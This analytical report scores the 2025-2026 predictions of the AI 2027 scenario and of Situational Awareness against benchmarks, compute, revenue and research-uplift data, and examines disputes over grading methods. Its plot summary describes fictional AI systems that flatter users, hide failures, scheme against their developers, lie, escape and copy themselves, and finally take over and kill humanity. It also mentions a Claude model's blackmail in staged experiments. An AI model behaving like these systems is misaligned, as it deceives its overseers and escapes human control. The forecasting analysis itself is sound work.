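# Scoring AI takeover scenarios' near-term predictions against 2025 and 2026 developments

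## The scenarios and their dated claims

*AI 2027* is a scenario, told almost month by month, of how artificial intelligence might get from the unreliable software assistants of 2025 to systems that no human controls. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025. It has one ending in which AI systems kill almost everybody in 2030 and another in which people narrowly keep control. Nobody can check either ending yet, but the early chapters cover 2025 and 2026 and contain specific predictions about test scores, sums of money and gigawatts. The five writers included these predictions hoping to "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right."

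Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to produce the scenario. His reputation as a forecaster rests largely on an August 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which launched the new scenario, Alexander praised the old one highly, though as a co-author of the new one he is not an independent judge. He also conceded three misses. Kokotajlo predicted two events later than they happened, dating the chip controls to mid-2024 (they came in late 2022) and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy to 2025 (also 2022). He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that never came. The 2021 post stopped at 2026. Kokotajlo had meant to continue to artificial general intelligence (AGI),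 roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, but he "chickened out", as he put it in an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The team wrote the sequel one period at a time, from the period up to mid-2025 through to an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. In an August 2026 interview for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland dated the first draft to early 2024. Dean, who worked part-time, handled computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

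According to Lifland, the team worked out the figures for computing power early and could easily adjust them afterwards. Moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, so they mostly left the dates alone. They aimed for a story that was as plausible as possible at that level of detail, which is a lower standard than being likely. Lifland put the chance of AIs having the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. The team also didn't simply string together the most likely event for each month, which would have made the story too calm. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the best guess for every month is that it won't happen, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. So a miss on some colourful detail is weak evidence against the team, and a hit on a broad trend is only modest evidence for the plot they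 built on it.

### The most likely year and the median

The 2027 in the title is the single year in which the authors thought superhuman AI was most likely to arrive (the mode), not the date by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived (the median). The two differ when a forecaster sees a limit on how soon something could happen but no limit on how late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over the decades after. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

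The real gap was about that size. Between the summer of 2024 and publication, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028, and the others had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about one future in five would move at least as quickly. Astral Codex Ten carried this caveat at the launch, so it was not a later retreat, although the website added a prominent note about it only in November 2025.

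So the authors expected events to run somewhat behind the scenario's calendar, roughly speaking, and events exactly on schedule would be faster than most of them expected. This makes the scenario harder to refute, and a grader who excuses every delay by pointing to the medians is no longer testing it. The allowance for delay applies mainly to the date of takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). Graders can hold the authors to the benchmark figures for 2025 and 2026, which they introduced with a plain "we forecast" or "we predict", although those figures probably lean a little fast too because they were chosen to lead up to a 2027 takeoff.

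### From public trends to secret systems

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. Companies advertise them as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but they bungle tasks, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. Meanwhile, more specialised agents begin to change the coding and research professions. In *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland quantified this picture using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring methods for comparing models. On OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks, they forecast a score of 65% for mid-2025, compared with 38% for OpenAI's existing Operator agent and 70% for a typical skilled person without special expertise.

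In late 2025 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is building the largest data centres in the world and finishes training Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a research uplift of 1.5. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up some kind of work, so the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of all AI progress in the scenario's estimate, continues at its old rate, so overall progress is only about 1.25 times as fast. Research uplift includes the time spent waiting for experiments to run, so coding uplift, the speed-up of programmers' work alone, can be much larger.

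A trained model is stored as a long list of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. In the scenario, China has about an eighth of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. Its government begins to pool its companies' efforts around a national champion called DeepCent, and its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. Late in the year, OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 at a tenth of the price, and AI starts to take some jobs.

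The authors based their forecasts up to the end of 2026 heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In their forecasts for later years, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so progress no longer follows those straight lines. They called this later part much less predictable and thought that AI's advance from research engineer to superhuman in 2027 might plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

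Outsiders could also observe less from the same point. Earlier claims about test scores, prices, revenue and street protests can be checked against public information. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, and only about 200 employees, 50 officials and a number of Chinese spies know what it can do. If events like these took place, most of the world would not know. Parts of the 2026 story are already hard to check, because OpenBrain's research uplift is an internal figure and the spies' plans are secret.

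In the scenario, China steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027. Agent-3 follows in March. It is the scenario's Superhuman Coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best company engineer does, faster and more cheaply. The argument for that date relies on the time horizon of AI models. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. AI 2027 estimated that if the trend kept speeding up, models would by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person years. The estimate depends on the doublings getting shorter, because a steady four-month doubling would multiply the horizon by only 64 in two years, taking it from one hour to about eight working days.

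By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and raises research uplift to about 50. It is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and it covertly works against them. From this point the story depends on the goals of a secret system, which can't be inferred from trend lines. OpenBrain's safety researchers collect circumstantial evidence, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and in October a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

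The two endings diverge at that meeting. In the "race" branch, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the American and Chinese systems later make a deal disguised as a peace treaty. In mid-2030 they kill the human population with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" branch, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Researchers catch Agent-4 copies in contradictory lies, shut the model down and build replacements whose reasoning people can read.

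The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible. They recommend neither ending. Lifland told AXRP that a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were. They had also tried for some time to write a good outcome that did not depend on solving the problem within a few months, but could not make the geopolitics believable.

### The claims up to the end of 2026

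The table lists the main claims dated to 2025 or 2026. Most of the hardware figures are based on *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario. Dean measured computing power in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to one Nvidia H100, the standard chip for AI work in 2024. He multiplied expected growth in chip efficiency (1.35 times a year) by expected growth in chip production (1.65 times), and concluded that the world's stock would grow about 2.25 times a year. He also expected the leading company's share to grow 1.5 times a year, so its own supply would grow about 3.4 times.

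| Domain | Dated claims |
|---|---|
| Agents | Mid-2025: 65% on OSWorld, but little widespread use. Early 2026: 80%, level with a skilled non-expert. |
| Coding | Mid-2025: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes. Early 2026: a score of 1.3 on RE-Bench, matching top experts given eight hours on well-defined AI engineering tasks. |
| Research uplift | Early 2026: 1.5. Around the turn of 2027: 2, with the latest version of Agent-1. |
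| Compute | Late 2025: OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100-equivalents drawing 2 gigawatts. End of 2026: OpenBrain needs 6 gigawatts; the world stock is 40 million H100-equivalents, in Dean's projection. |
| Money | During 2025: AI companies' revenues triple, yearly data-centre spending doubles to $400 billion, OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion. 2026: OpenBrain earns $35 billion; the stock market rises 30%. |
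| Jobs | Late 2026: turmoil in the market for junior software engineers; high pay for people who can manage teams of AIs. |
| Security | Early 2026: 85% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark; OpenBrain can resist only low-priority attacks by capable groups. Mid-2026: better defences, but none adequate against states. No theft of weights before February 2027. |
| Misbehaviour | Late 2025: Agent-1 often flatters its users and, in a few staged tests, hides evidence of failure; ordinary use brings no incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024. |
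| China | Mid-2026: about 12% of world AI compute; DeepCent six months behind; almost half of national compute pooled, and over 80% of new chips sent to one site. |
| Politics | Late 2026: 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington; the Department of Defense begins to contract with OpenBrain directly. |

Some of these rows are harder to grade than they look. OpenBrain stands for whichever American company leads, with rivals three to nine months behind, so a grader has to decide whether one real company must match every row or whether the leader may differ from row to row. Dean expected the leading company to reach a run rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026. A run rate is current revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a company growing that fast, it is consistent with $35 billion booked over the year. The scenario's side panel lists $1 trillion of global AI capital expenditure for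 2026, but that is the cost of owning all the computing power then in use. Dean's figure for the year's data-centre spending is $600 billion. The side panel puts worldwide AI power demand at 38 gigawatts and Dean's table puts it at 29, so a verdict on that claim could depend on which figure a grader uses.

Dean described his projections of chip production and of who would own the chips as relatively independent of the story, unlike those of the leading company's revenue and power use, which assume the rapid AI progress it describes. If revenue or power use falls short, the cause could therefore be slower AI progress as much as errors in his calculations.

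The wording of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has also changed since publication. In a copy from July 2025, the Department of Defense quietly begins contracting with OpenBrain; in the current website version, it scales up such contracts "quietly but significantly". The table uses the earlier version because a forecast should be judged by its original wording.

One other recent forecast with its own scorecards is *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, also a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027*. It makes its case in a book-length series of essays. Aschenbrenner counted how many factors of ten AI had gained from bigger computers and better algorithms, added the gains from turning chatbots into agents, and extended the count forward to conclude that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He then argued that automated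 AI research could compress a decade of progress into a year or less, that companies would race to build computing clusters costing up to a trillion dollars, that their security against Chinese espionage was hopelessly weak, and that the American government would end up running its own AGI project. *AI 2027* uses much of the same material in its plot. Aschenbrenner discussed the danger of losing control of superintelligent systems as a technical problem he thought solvable, and he did not present a scenario in which they take over.

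## How the AI 2027 authors measure reality's pace

AI 2027's pace measure converts every miss into time, because benchmark scores, company valuations and chip stocks have no common unit and their misses can't be averaged directly. For each forecast, the pace is how far reality has moved along the scenario's calendar divided by how far the real calendar has moved. A pace of 1 means reality is on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as the scenario.

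The AI Futures Project set out the procedure in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). A forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it or "veering off in a different direction entirely". If they are following it, the forecaster estimates their speed and shifts the rest of the scenario to match. The pace estimate is therefore meaningful only while events resemble the scenario. In August, for instance, the AI Futures Project judged that China had probably not merged its AI companies' efforts in the way the mid-2026 chapter describes. The pace estimate does not reflect a miss like that, because there is no speed to measure.

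### Working out a single pace

The calculation needs a starting value, a predicted path and a current value. The start is April 2025, when the scenario came out. The path takes some judgement, because the scenario gives values for only a few dates and the grader has to draw a line between them. Write f(t) for the path's value at date t, t₀ for the start, t₁ for the date of grading and v for the real value on that date. The grader finds the date s at which f(s) = v, and then

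pace = (s − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀).

For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when AI 2027 was published. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so the actual pace was 2/6, or 33%, of the predicted one.

The authors' own spreadsheet had 44%, according to a comment Lifland left on Steve Newman's blog, Second Thoughts. The difference is probably due to rounding. A pace of 44% over six months corresponds to about 2.6 months of story, which places the fictional $500 billion around 20 June instead of at the start of the month. When only half a year has passed, a three-week shift can raise a grade by a third.

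Valuations also move in jumps, because a private company usually gets a new one when it sells shares. The grade for valuation therefore depends heavily on when the last funding round closed. When Lifland wrote that comment, a few months after the grading, he thought valuation was "about on trend". A metric that can go from 44% to roughly 100% in a few months is a poor guide to the underlying pace.

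The choice of path can affect the grade as much as the dates do. The authors graded METR's time horizon at 1.04 against a central path from their April 2025 model, but at 0.66 against the path on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error.

### From fifteen grades to one number

The February grading covered developments through 2025 and gave a headline figure of roughly 65%. The authors first combined the grades within each category, such as compute, or revenue and valuation, and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on whether they used means or medians. When they treated every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

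Much of that gap comes from how heavily a plain average weights computing power. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, giving it 47% of the weight, and the authors found compute growth mostly on pace. As a rough reconstruction, suppose the seven compute predictions averaged exactly 1. The other eight must then have averaged 0.53 for all 15 to average 0.75. If compute were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four averaged 0.53, the overall pace would drop to 0.62, inside the authors' range, without any change to the individual grades.

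The authors preferred the lower figure because they consider compute less central than other areas to tracking AI progress. They are mostly unsure how capable a given amount of compute will make an AI, and they can track capability directly. This is reasonable, because a plain average weights each subject by how many numbers the authors wrote down about it, and they wrote down many about chips.

Weighting the categories equally is also a choice, and the same problem arises within each category. Lifland explained on Second Thoughts that the spreadsheet's 80% for money was the average of a revenue grade and a valuation grade. Since valuation scored 44%, revenue must have scored about 116%. A grader who thinks customers' payments are better evidence than investors' expectations could enter 116% for the category, and one who thinks the reverse could enter 44%.

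The median of 84% is above the mean because a few very low grades pull the mean down. The median isn't affected by how low those grades are, which is convenient if they are measurement errors but a serious omission if they concern what matters most.

### The July and August revisions

In July 2026 the authors added a note to the February post, saying that the pace was more like 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) presented the full regrading on 16 August and estimated that reality was going about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. The authors gave a range because the result depended on which metrics they included and how they combined them.

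Part of the rise from 65% probably reflected an acceleration in AI progress. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already shortened their forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous few months. But the list of predictions had also changed. The AI Futures Project removed what it called old predictions, which were the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the compute figures for late 2025, and left out DeepCent's computing budget for lack of data on the company's real counterpart. It also estimated research uplift separately for publicly available models and companies' internal ones, whereas in February it had graded both forecasts against a single number.

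These changes moved the average pace in different directions. One discarded benchmark forecast was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%, a pace of about 19% assuming linear progress, so dropping this forecast raises the average. Dropping compute predictions that were mostly on schedule lowers a plain average and may have little effect on an average of categories. A fair comparison of the February and August figures would need both lists graded on both dates, though there is a case for retiring old forecasts, since a missed benchmark forecast from summer 2025 is little evidence of how fast AI is progressing in summer 2026.

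August's worst grade was for the public salience of AI, which the authors measured with a survey. They called it their biggest predictive error but wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more salient to them than it had a year before. Under their formula, a metric that doesn't move has a pace of zero, no matter how much else changes. One zero among ten grades lowers the mean by a tenth and may barely affect the median.

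### Research uplift and the 17% figure

The formula is harder to apply to research uplift, because the authors have to estimate uplift and they revised its starting value after publication. A METR trial published after AI 2027 found that open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In replies to readers of the February post, the AI Futures Project explained that its original estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for early 2025. Uplift had therefore barely risen above the scenario's April level, and the spreadsheet put its pace at 17% of the scenario's.

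The formula can understate the pace of progress when the authors lower their starting estimate. As a hypothetical example, suppose they estimate that uplift is 1.2 in April 2025 and forecast a steady rise to 1.5 over nine months. Nine months later, they estimate that uplift is 1.3 and lower their April 2025 estimate to 1.0. Uplift has risen by 0.3, as they forecast, but the formula gives a pace of 3/9, or 33%, because the original forecast reached 1.3 after three months.

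The lag in this example stays at six months. After 18 months, uplift is 1.6, a level the path reached after 12 months, so the measured pace is 67%. After 30 months, it is 80%. Over the whole example, the measured pace more than doubles even though uplift grows at a steady rate. A starting estimate that was too high therefore lowers the early measurements most, and part of any later improvement comes only from the shrinking effect of that error.

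The low grade is still meaningful, because if AI has to reach a certain uplift before a takeoff can begin, starting from a lower level delays the takeoff. The authors accepted this in August, when they wrote that the low figure reflected a real way in which reality was behind schedule, but that "pace" described it poorly. A lag in months would describe it better.

Newman took up the 17% figure in a Second Thoughts post framed around AI 2027. He argued that research uplift was the most important component of the forecast and stood at only 17% of what the authors had predicted. He said the 65% headline mostly reflected measures without a direct link to real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied in the comments. Kokotajlo wrote that the line had roughly the slope they had expected but sat lower on the graph, and that this was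 very different from progress at 17% of the expected speed. He added that revenue, which does have a direct link to real-world ability, had since overtaken the forecast.

Lifland called the point "reasonable to bring up" but objected that uplift was an educated guess and that its grade came mostly from the revised baseline. He also corrected Newman's reading of the 17% figure, which described the pace of progress, not the level of uplift. Confusingly, he wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be 83% of the predicted pace. He almost certainly meant 17% as fast, since he was explaining in the same comment why the number was so low. Newman thanked them and added corrections to his post.

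Newman misread the number, but his complaint about the weights still holds. Research uplift drives the scenario's 2027 takeoff, so an average that treats it as one category among several can be high even if the uplift is missing. The authors reply that they can't measure uplift well, which is true and is a reason to put wide error bars on the overall pace. The 58–66% range is much too narrow for that, because it shows only how the result changes when the same grades are averaged in slightly different ways.

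### Stretching the calendar

The authors grade the scenario's past predictions to adjust their forecasts. If reality keeps moving at a fixed fraction of the scenario's speed, the time to each later event is the scenario's time divided by that fraction. The scenario has its Superhuman Coder in March 2027, 23 months after April 2025. Dividing 23 by 0.65 gives about 35 months, or March 2028. The table shows the same calculation for the other published figures and for superintelligence, which arrives in the scenario in December 2027, 32 months after the start.

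| Pace | Origin of the figure | Superhuman Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, low end by category | August 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | February, headline | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 70% | August, low end | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| 75% | February, mean of single predictions; also the July note | November 2027 | November 2028 |
| 84% | February, median of single predictions | July 2027 | June 2028 |
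| 90% | August, high end | June 2027 | April 2028 |

February's grades put the Superhuman Coder anywhere from July 2027 to August 2028, depending on how they are averaged. The 13-month spread comes entirely from the averaging method and doesn't include any uncertainty about the grades themselves.

The authors' published dates differ slightly because they count from another milestone. In February they treated the takeoff as lasting all of 2027, so at 65% of the scenario's pace it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August they applied the method to the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a somewhat lower bar than the Superhuman Coder, and they dated it to the start of 2027 in the scenario. Their formula for a 75% pace, (2027 − 2025.25) × (1/0.75) + 2025.25, gives about 2027.6,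 or mid-2027. At 60% it gives early 2028.

In February the authors also adjusted the stretched dates for a slowdown they expected in the growth of training compute and research staff. This slowdown should make a company's progress slower until AI does enough of the research to compensate. To estimate the effect, they used the AI Futures Model, their mathematical model of AI progress. They first tuned it to reproduce the stretched takeoff with no slowdown in compute or staff, then added the slowdown. The resulting takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, starting roughly half a year later and ending about a year later than before. They noted that the model leaves out AI's help in designing better hardware, which would shorten the takeoff.

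This adjustment already departs from the idea that a delay stretches every stage equally, which holds only if AI progresses at a constant fraction of the scenario's speed at every capability level. If that fraction is 0.65, every interval grows by a factor of 1/0.65, and the nine months from Superhuman Coder to superintelligence become about 14. If progress falls further behind the scenario as compute growth slows, the later intervals grow by more than that. If AI instead started from a lower level than the authors believed, as with research uplift, every event may slip by the same number of months while the takeoff stays as short as in the scenario.

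The February grade doesn't show whether progress will stay slower than AI 2027 predicted or remain behind by a fixed amount. A pace of 65% over nine months is a lag of about three months. The Superhuman Coder would arrive in March 2028, a year later than predicted, if the pace stays at 65%, but in June 2027 if the lag never grows.

The August figures offer a weak test of whether the stretch is constant. About 16 and a half months had passed by then, so at a constant 65% the lag should have grown to nearly six months. The authors' range of 70–90% corresponds to a lag of about two to five months, and their central 75% to about four. So the lag grew less than a constant stretch implies, and possibly not at all. This doesn't support a constant stretch, but it doesn't refute one either, because the authors had changed the list of predictions in between.

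The authors have never based their forecasts only on stretching the scenario's timeline. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, later than the stretched date, but he still expected the takeoff that followed to last only about a year, as in the original scenario. In August, he moved his Automated Coder forecast earlier by just one month to account for the 75% pace.

Evidence from November makes a single stretching factor even harder to defend. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used a METR report about Anthropic to put the AI-driven acceleration of progress five months ahead of the scenario, which would be a pace of about 1.26 over 19 months. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind that report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The writer Ramez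 Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached the opposite result by measuring the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI. That length grew far more slowly from June to October than it does in the scenario.

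## Independent scorecards and disputes over grading

Outsiders began grading AI 2027 within four months of its publication, and two early graders reached nearly opposite verdicts on the same pair of forecasts. For mid-2025, the scenario had predicted scores of 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025), a LessWrong post, put the best published scores at 45.2% and 75%. It suggested that the two milestones might take twice as long as predicted, which would put self-improving AI in 2029 if everything else slipped in proportion. Less than three months later, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gave the scores as 62% and 82% and called the predictions late "by weeks, not months".

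Better models had come out between the gradings. But the graders also used different versions of OSWorld and different kinds of score on SWE-bench, so part of the apparent progress came from changes in how it was measured.

### Verdicts on the whole scenario

An independent tracker covers far more of AI 2027. Its keeper split the scenario into 53 predictions and assigns each prediction one of six statuses, using AI agents to gather the evidence and approving every change by hand. In April 2026, the count was 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. The keeper combined the first three groups to report that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were at least on schedule. Excluding the nine untestable predictions would raise this to 61%, and also excluding the "emerging" ones, where the evidence is still thin, would raise it to 87%.

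The keeper also saw a pattern of risks arriving before the capabilities expected to produce them. Benchmark scores and compute were mostly behind schedule, while several developments in security and in dealings between AI companies and the military had come early. The most prominent was the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws. But that ability is itself a capability, and much of the pattern comes from classifying it as a security development. When a reader questioned the claim, the keeper narrowed it to a few items, such as the RE-Bench score and research uplift, and agreed that overall benchmark progress looked roughly on schedule.

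*AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard from February, also puts the arrival of alignment problems 12 to 18 months ahead of the scenario, but grades capabilities as on track or slightly ahead. The largest lead it reports depends on a loose match between Agent-4's scheming, which happens during normal work, and blackmail by a Claude model, which happened in situations researchers had set up for controlled experiments.

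FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) has no tally of right and wrong predictions. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that contributed its own, more cautious dates to the AI 2027 team's timelines forecast, so it is not a complete outsider. Its reviewer conceded that a story is hard to evaluate because nobody can measure how many details were right, then compared passages from the scenario with news events and found many of them "scarily close". The reviewer moved FutureSearch's forecast for the Superhuman Coder one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031. That is a small change for such an alarmed review, but probably a sensible one, because matching passages can't show how many others have no match. The reviewer did name China as one large absence.

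Steve Newman's essay on Second Thoughts, which prompted the dispute over research uplift, is also more a review than a scorecard. Newman contrasted an "explosive" view of AI's future with an "it's complicated" view, and argued that their predictions do not diverge until strong AGI arrives. If so, a scorecard for 2025 and 2026 could not help anyone choose between them. Lifland objected in the comments that plenty of evidence would appear earlier, though it would take care to interpret. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and changed "do not diverge" to "do not diverge much". Newman had also faulted AI 2027 for predicting a wave of AI propaganda that had not appeared, and Kokotajlo corrected him, because that prediction came from Kokotajlo's own 2021 scenario.

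### Three scorecards for Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's essay series is easier to audit because much of it consists of straight lines on graphs. An audit in June 2025 compared those lines with public data and found investment, chip production and electricity use close to forecast. The largest single training clusters had roughly 100,000 to 150,000 H100-class chips, short of the 300,000 on the trend line, and revenue was several months behind forecast.

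In March 2026 Jamie Harris published a broader evaluation, *How did Leo do* (2026). Anthropic's Claude did the analysis, and Google's Gemini criticised it in two rounds. The evaluation called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, since he had predicted a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best available figure was $60 billion. Harris softened the wording after a commenter replied that this was within a factor of two and that it was not yet April. He also added a section on the US–China arms race after another reader pointed out that the evaluation had neglected it, though it was central to Aschenbrenner's argument.

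A third scorecard, from mid-2026, covered eight predictions. The grader judged three to be on track (model capability, growth in effective compute, and spending), one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Aschenbrenner's expectation that open-source models would fade was graded wrong because Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. The grader also discussed two claims that had fallen short, on revenue and on how shocking the new models would feel, but left them out of the table. Including them would raise the number of misses from one to three, equal to the number of predictions on track.

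### What other forecasters expected

None of these grades shows whether AI 2027 forecast better than an informed person would have without writing a story. A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, gives a rough baseline. It opened in late 2024, and 421 people forecast benchmark scores, company revenue and public concern for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

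| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | AI 2027's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 85% by mid-2025 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 65% by mid-2025, 80% by early 2026 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 85% by early 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.3 by early 2026 |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | OpenAI alone: $18 billion by end of 2025 |
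| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | No figure for 2025 |

Both AI 2027 and the survey's respondents predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than were achieved. The respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, while AI 2027's figure for OpenAI was close to the actual $20 billion. But AI 2027 had the advantage of being published months later, and the survey had given its respondents an OpenAI revenue figure from August 2024. Epoch estimated that even with an up-to-date starting figure, respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only about $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

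The scenario also did well on OSWorld once the real score was corrected. If "early 2026" runs to the end of April, a straight line between the scenario's two forecasts reaches 72.5% at the end of December 2025, almost exactly the real score. Epoch first reported that score as 66.3% and corrected it after publication. The uncorrected figure would have made the scenario look more than three months too fast.

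Half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction, so they were not a sceptical control group. Those who expected the machines by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected them later. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the opposite of what AI enthusiasts are usually criticised for.

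### Vague, stale and conditional claims

In the scenario, the personal assistants of mid-2025 "struggle to get widespread usage". Both the AI Futures Project and *Checking in on AI-2027* marked this as correct. But the prediction gives no number of users, so it might have been marked correct whether an agent had ten thousand users or ten million. Companies in the scenario also "frequently" update their models. The authors thought this had come true, and cited three OpenAI models that probably shared one base. A reader who took "frequently" to mean daily or weekly retraining gave them a B or B-minus.

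Dates can also be vague. Lifland told wingspan that the mid-2025 figures were for the end of August, because every number in the text refers to the end of its period. He admitted that he had never made this clear and that the middle of the period was a natural reading. Under Lifland's end-of-August date, the July check was six weeks early, though he mostly agreed with its conclusion.

Some of the scenario's predictions use words for which no measurement exists. In the story, OpenBrain assures the government that Agent-1 is "aligned", meaning that it will refuse malicious requests. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading objected that, until researchers can inspect a model's workings much better, "'aligned' is a claim, not a measurement." A grader can check whether a company gives such an assurance, but not yet whether the model is aligned in the deeper sense that matters to the story.

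Other claims were already true when the scenario was published. An early tracker advertised "100% accuracy" in May 2025, but wingspan pointed out that its confirmed items were either very general, obvious (the better agents are expensive) or already true at publication. The authors conceded that their long passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification was an easy prediction. A story needs background like this, but it should not count towards a hit rate.

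Conditional claims can go ungraded. In the scenario's late-2025 chapter, OpenBrain can train a model with 10^28 operations, a thousand times GPT-4's total, "once the new datacenters are up and running". If the data centres are late, the training claim remains untested, and it concerns only what the company could do. A grader can score the data centres' opening date separately and leave the training claim blank until they open.

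In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues announced that their timelines would now assume that AI development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Previously, their supplementary materials implied that they had adjusted for such delays, but some of them had assumed there would be none. The new rule makes the forecasts easier to interpret, but if governments do slow AI development, a missed date will no longer count against the authors, and it shouldn't count in their favour either.

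### Early events and near matches

Graders can also disagree about which sentence to score an event against. In the late-2025 chapter, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code also makes it "a good hacker". FutureSearch matched Mythos, announced in April 2026, to that sentence, which puts Mythos a few months behind the scenario. The 53-prediction tracker matched it to Agent-2 in early 2027, which puts it almost a year ahead. FutureSearch's choice seems safer, because Agent-2 could also escape, copy itself and evade detection, and the reviewer did not think Mythos had reached that level.

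The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic are harder to match to the scenario. The two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, more than a year before the scenario has the Department of Defense contracting directly with OpenBrain. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms, the Defense Secretary designated it a "supply chain risk", though a judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch compared this with a passage set in May 2027 in which "AI safety sympathizers" lose their positions because they might become whistleblowers. The events are politically similar, since in both a concern for safety looks like disloyalty. But a grader who accepts a government's dispute with a supplier as a match for a purge of employees could accept many other loose matches.

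Grading the event and its date separately would help, because a label such as "ahead" makes a timing error sound like a success. With separate grades, the contract prediction would be right in substance and wrong by over a year on timing.

### Choosing what to count

SWE-bench Verified is easier to grade because the forecast was a single number, 85%, with a date. Graders still had to choose a starting score and decide whether a model may make several attempts in parallel and submit the one that a second program rates highest. The AI Futures Project calculated that 19% of the predicted gain had occurred, using a starting score of 72%, roughly that of OpenAI's o3, and a final score of 74.5%. With a starting score of 65.4%, the highest on the benchmark's own leaderboard at publication, the same final score is 46% of the predicted gain. With parallel attempts counted at both ends, Claude models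 went from 70.3% to 80.2%, which is 67% of the predicted gain.

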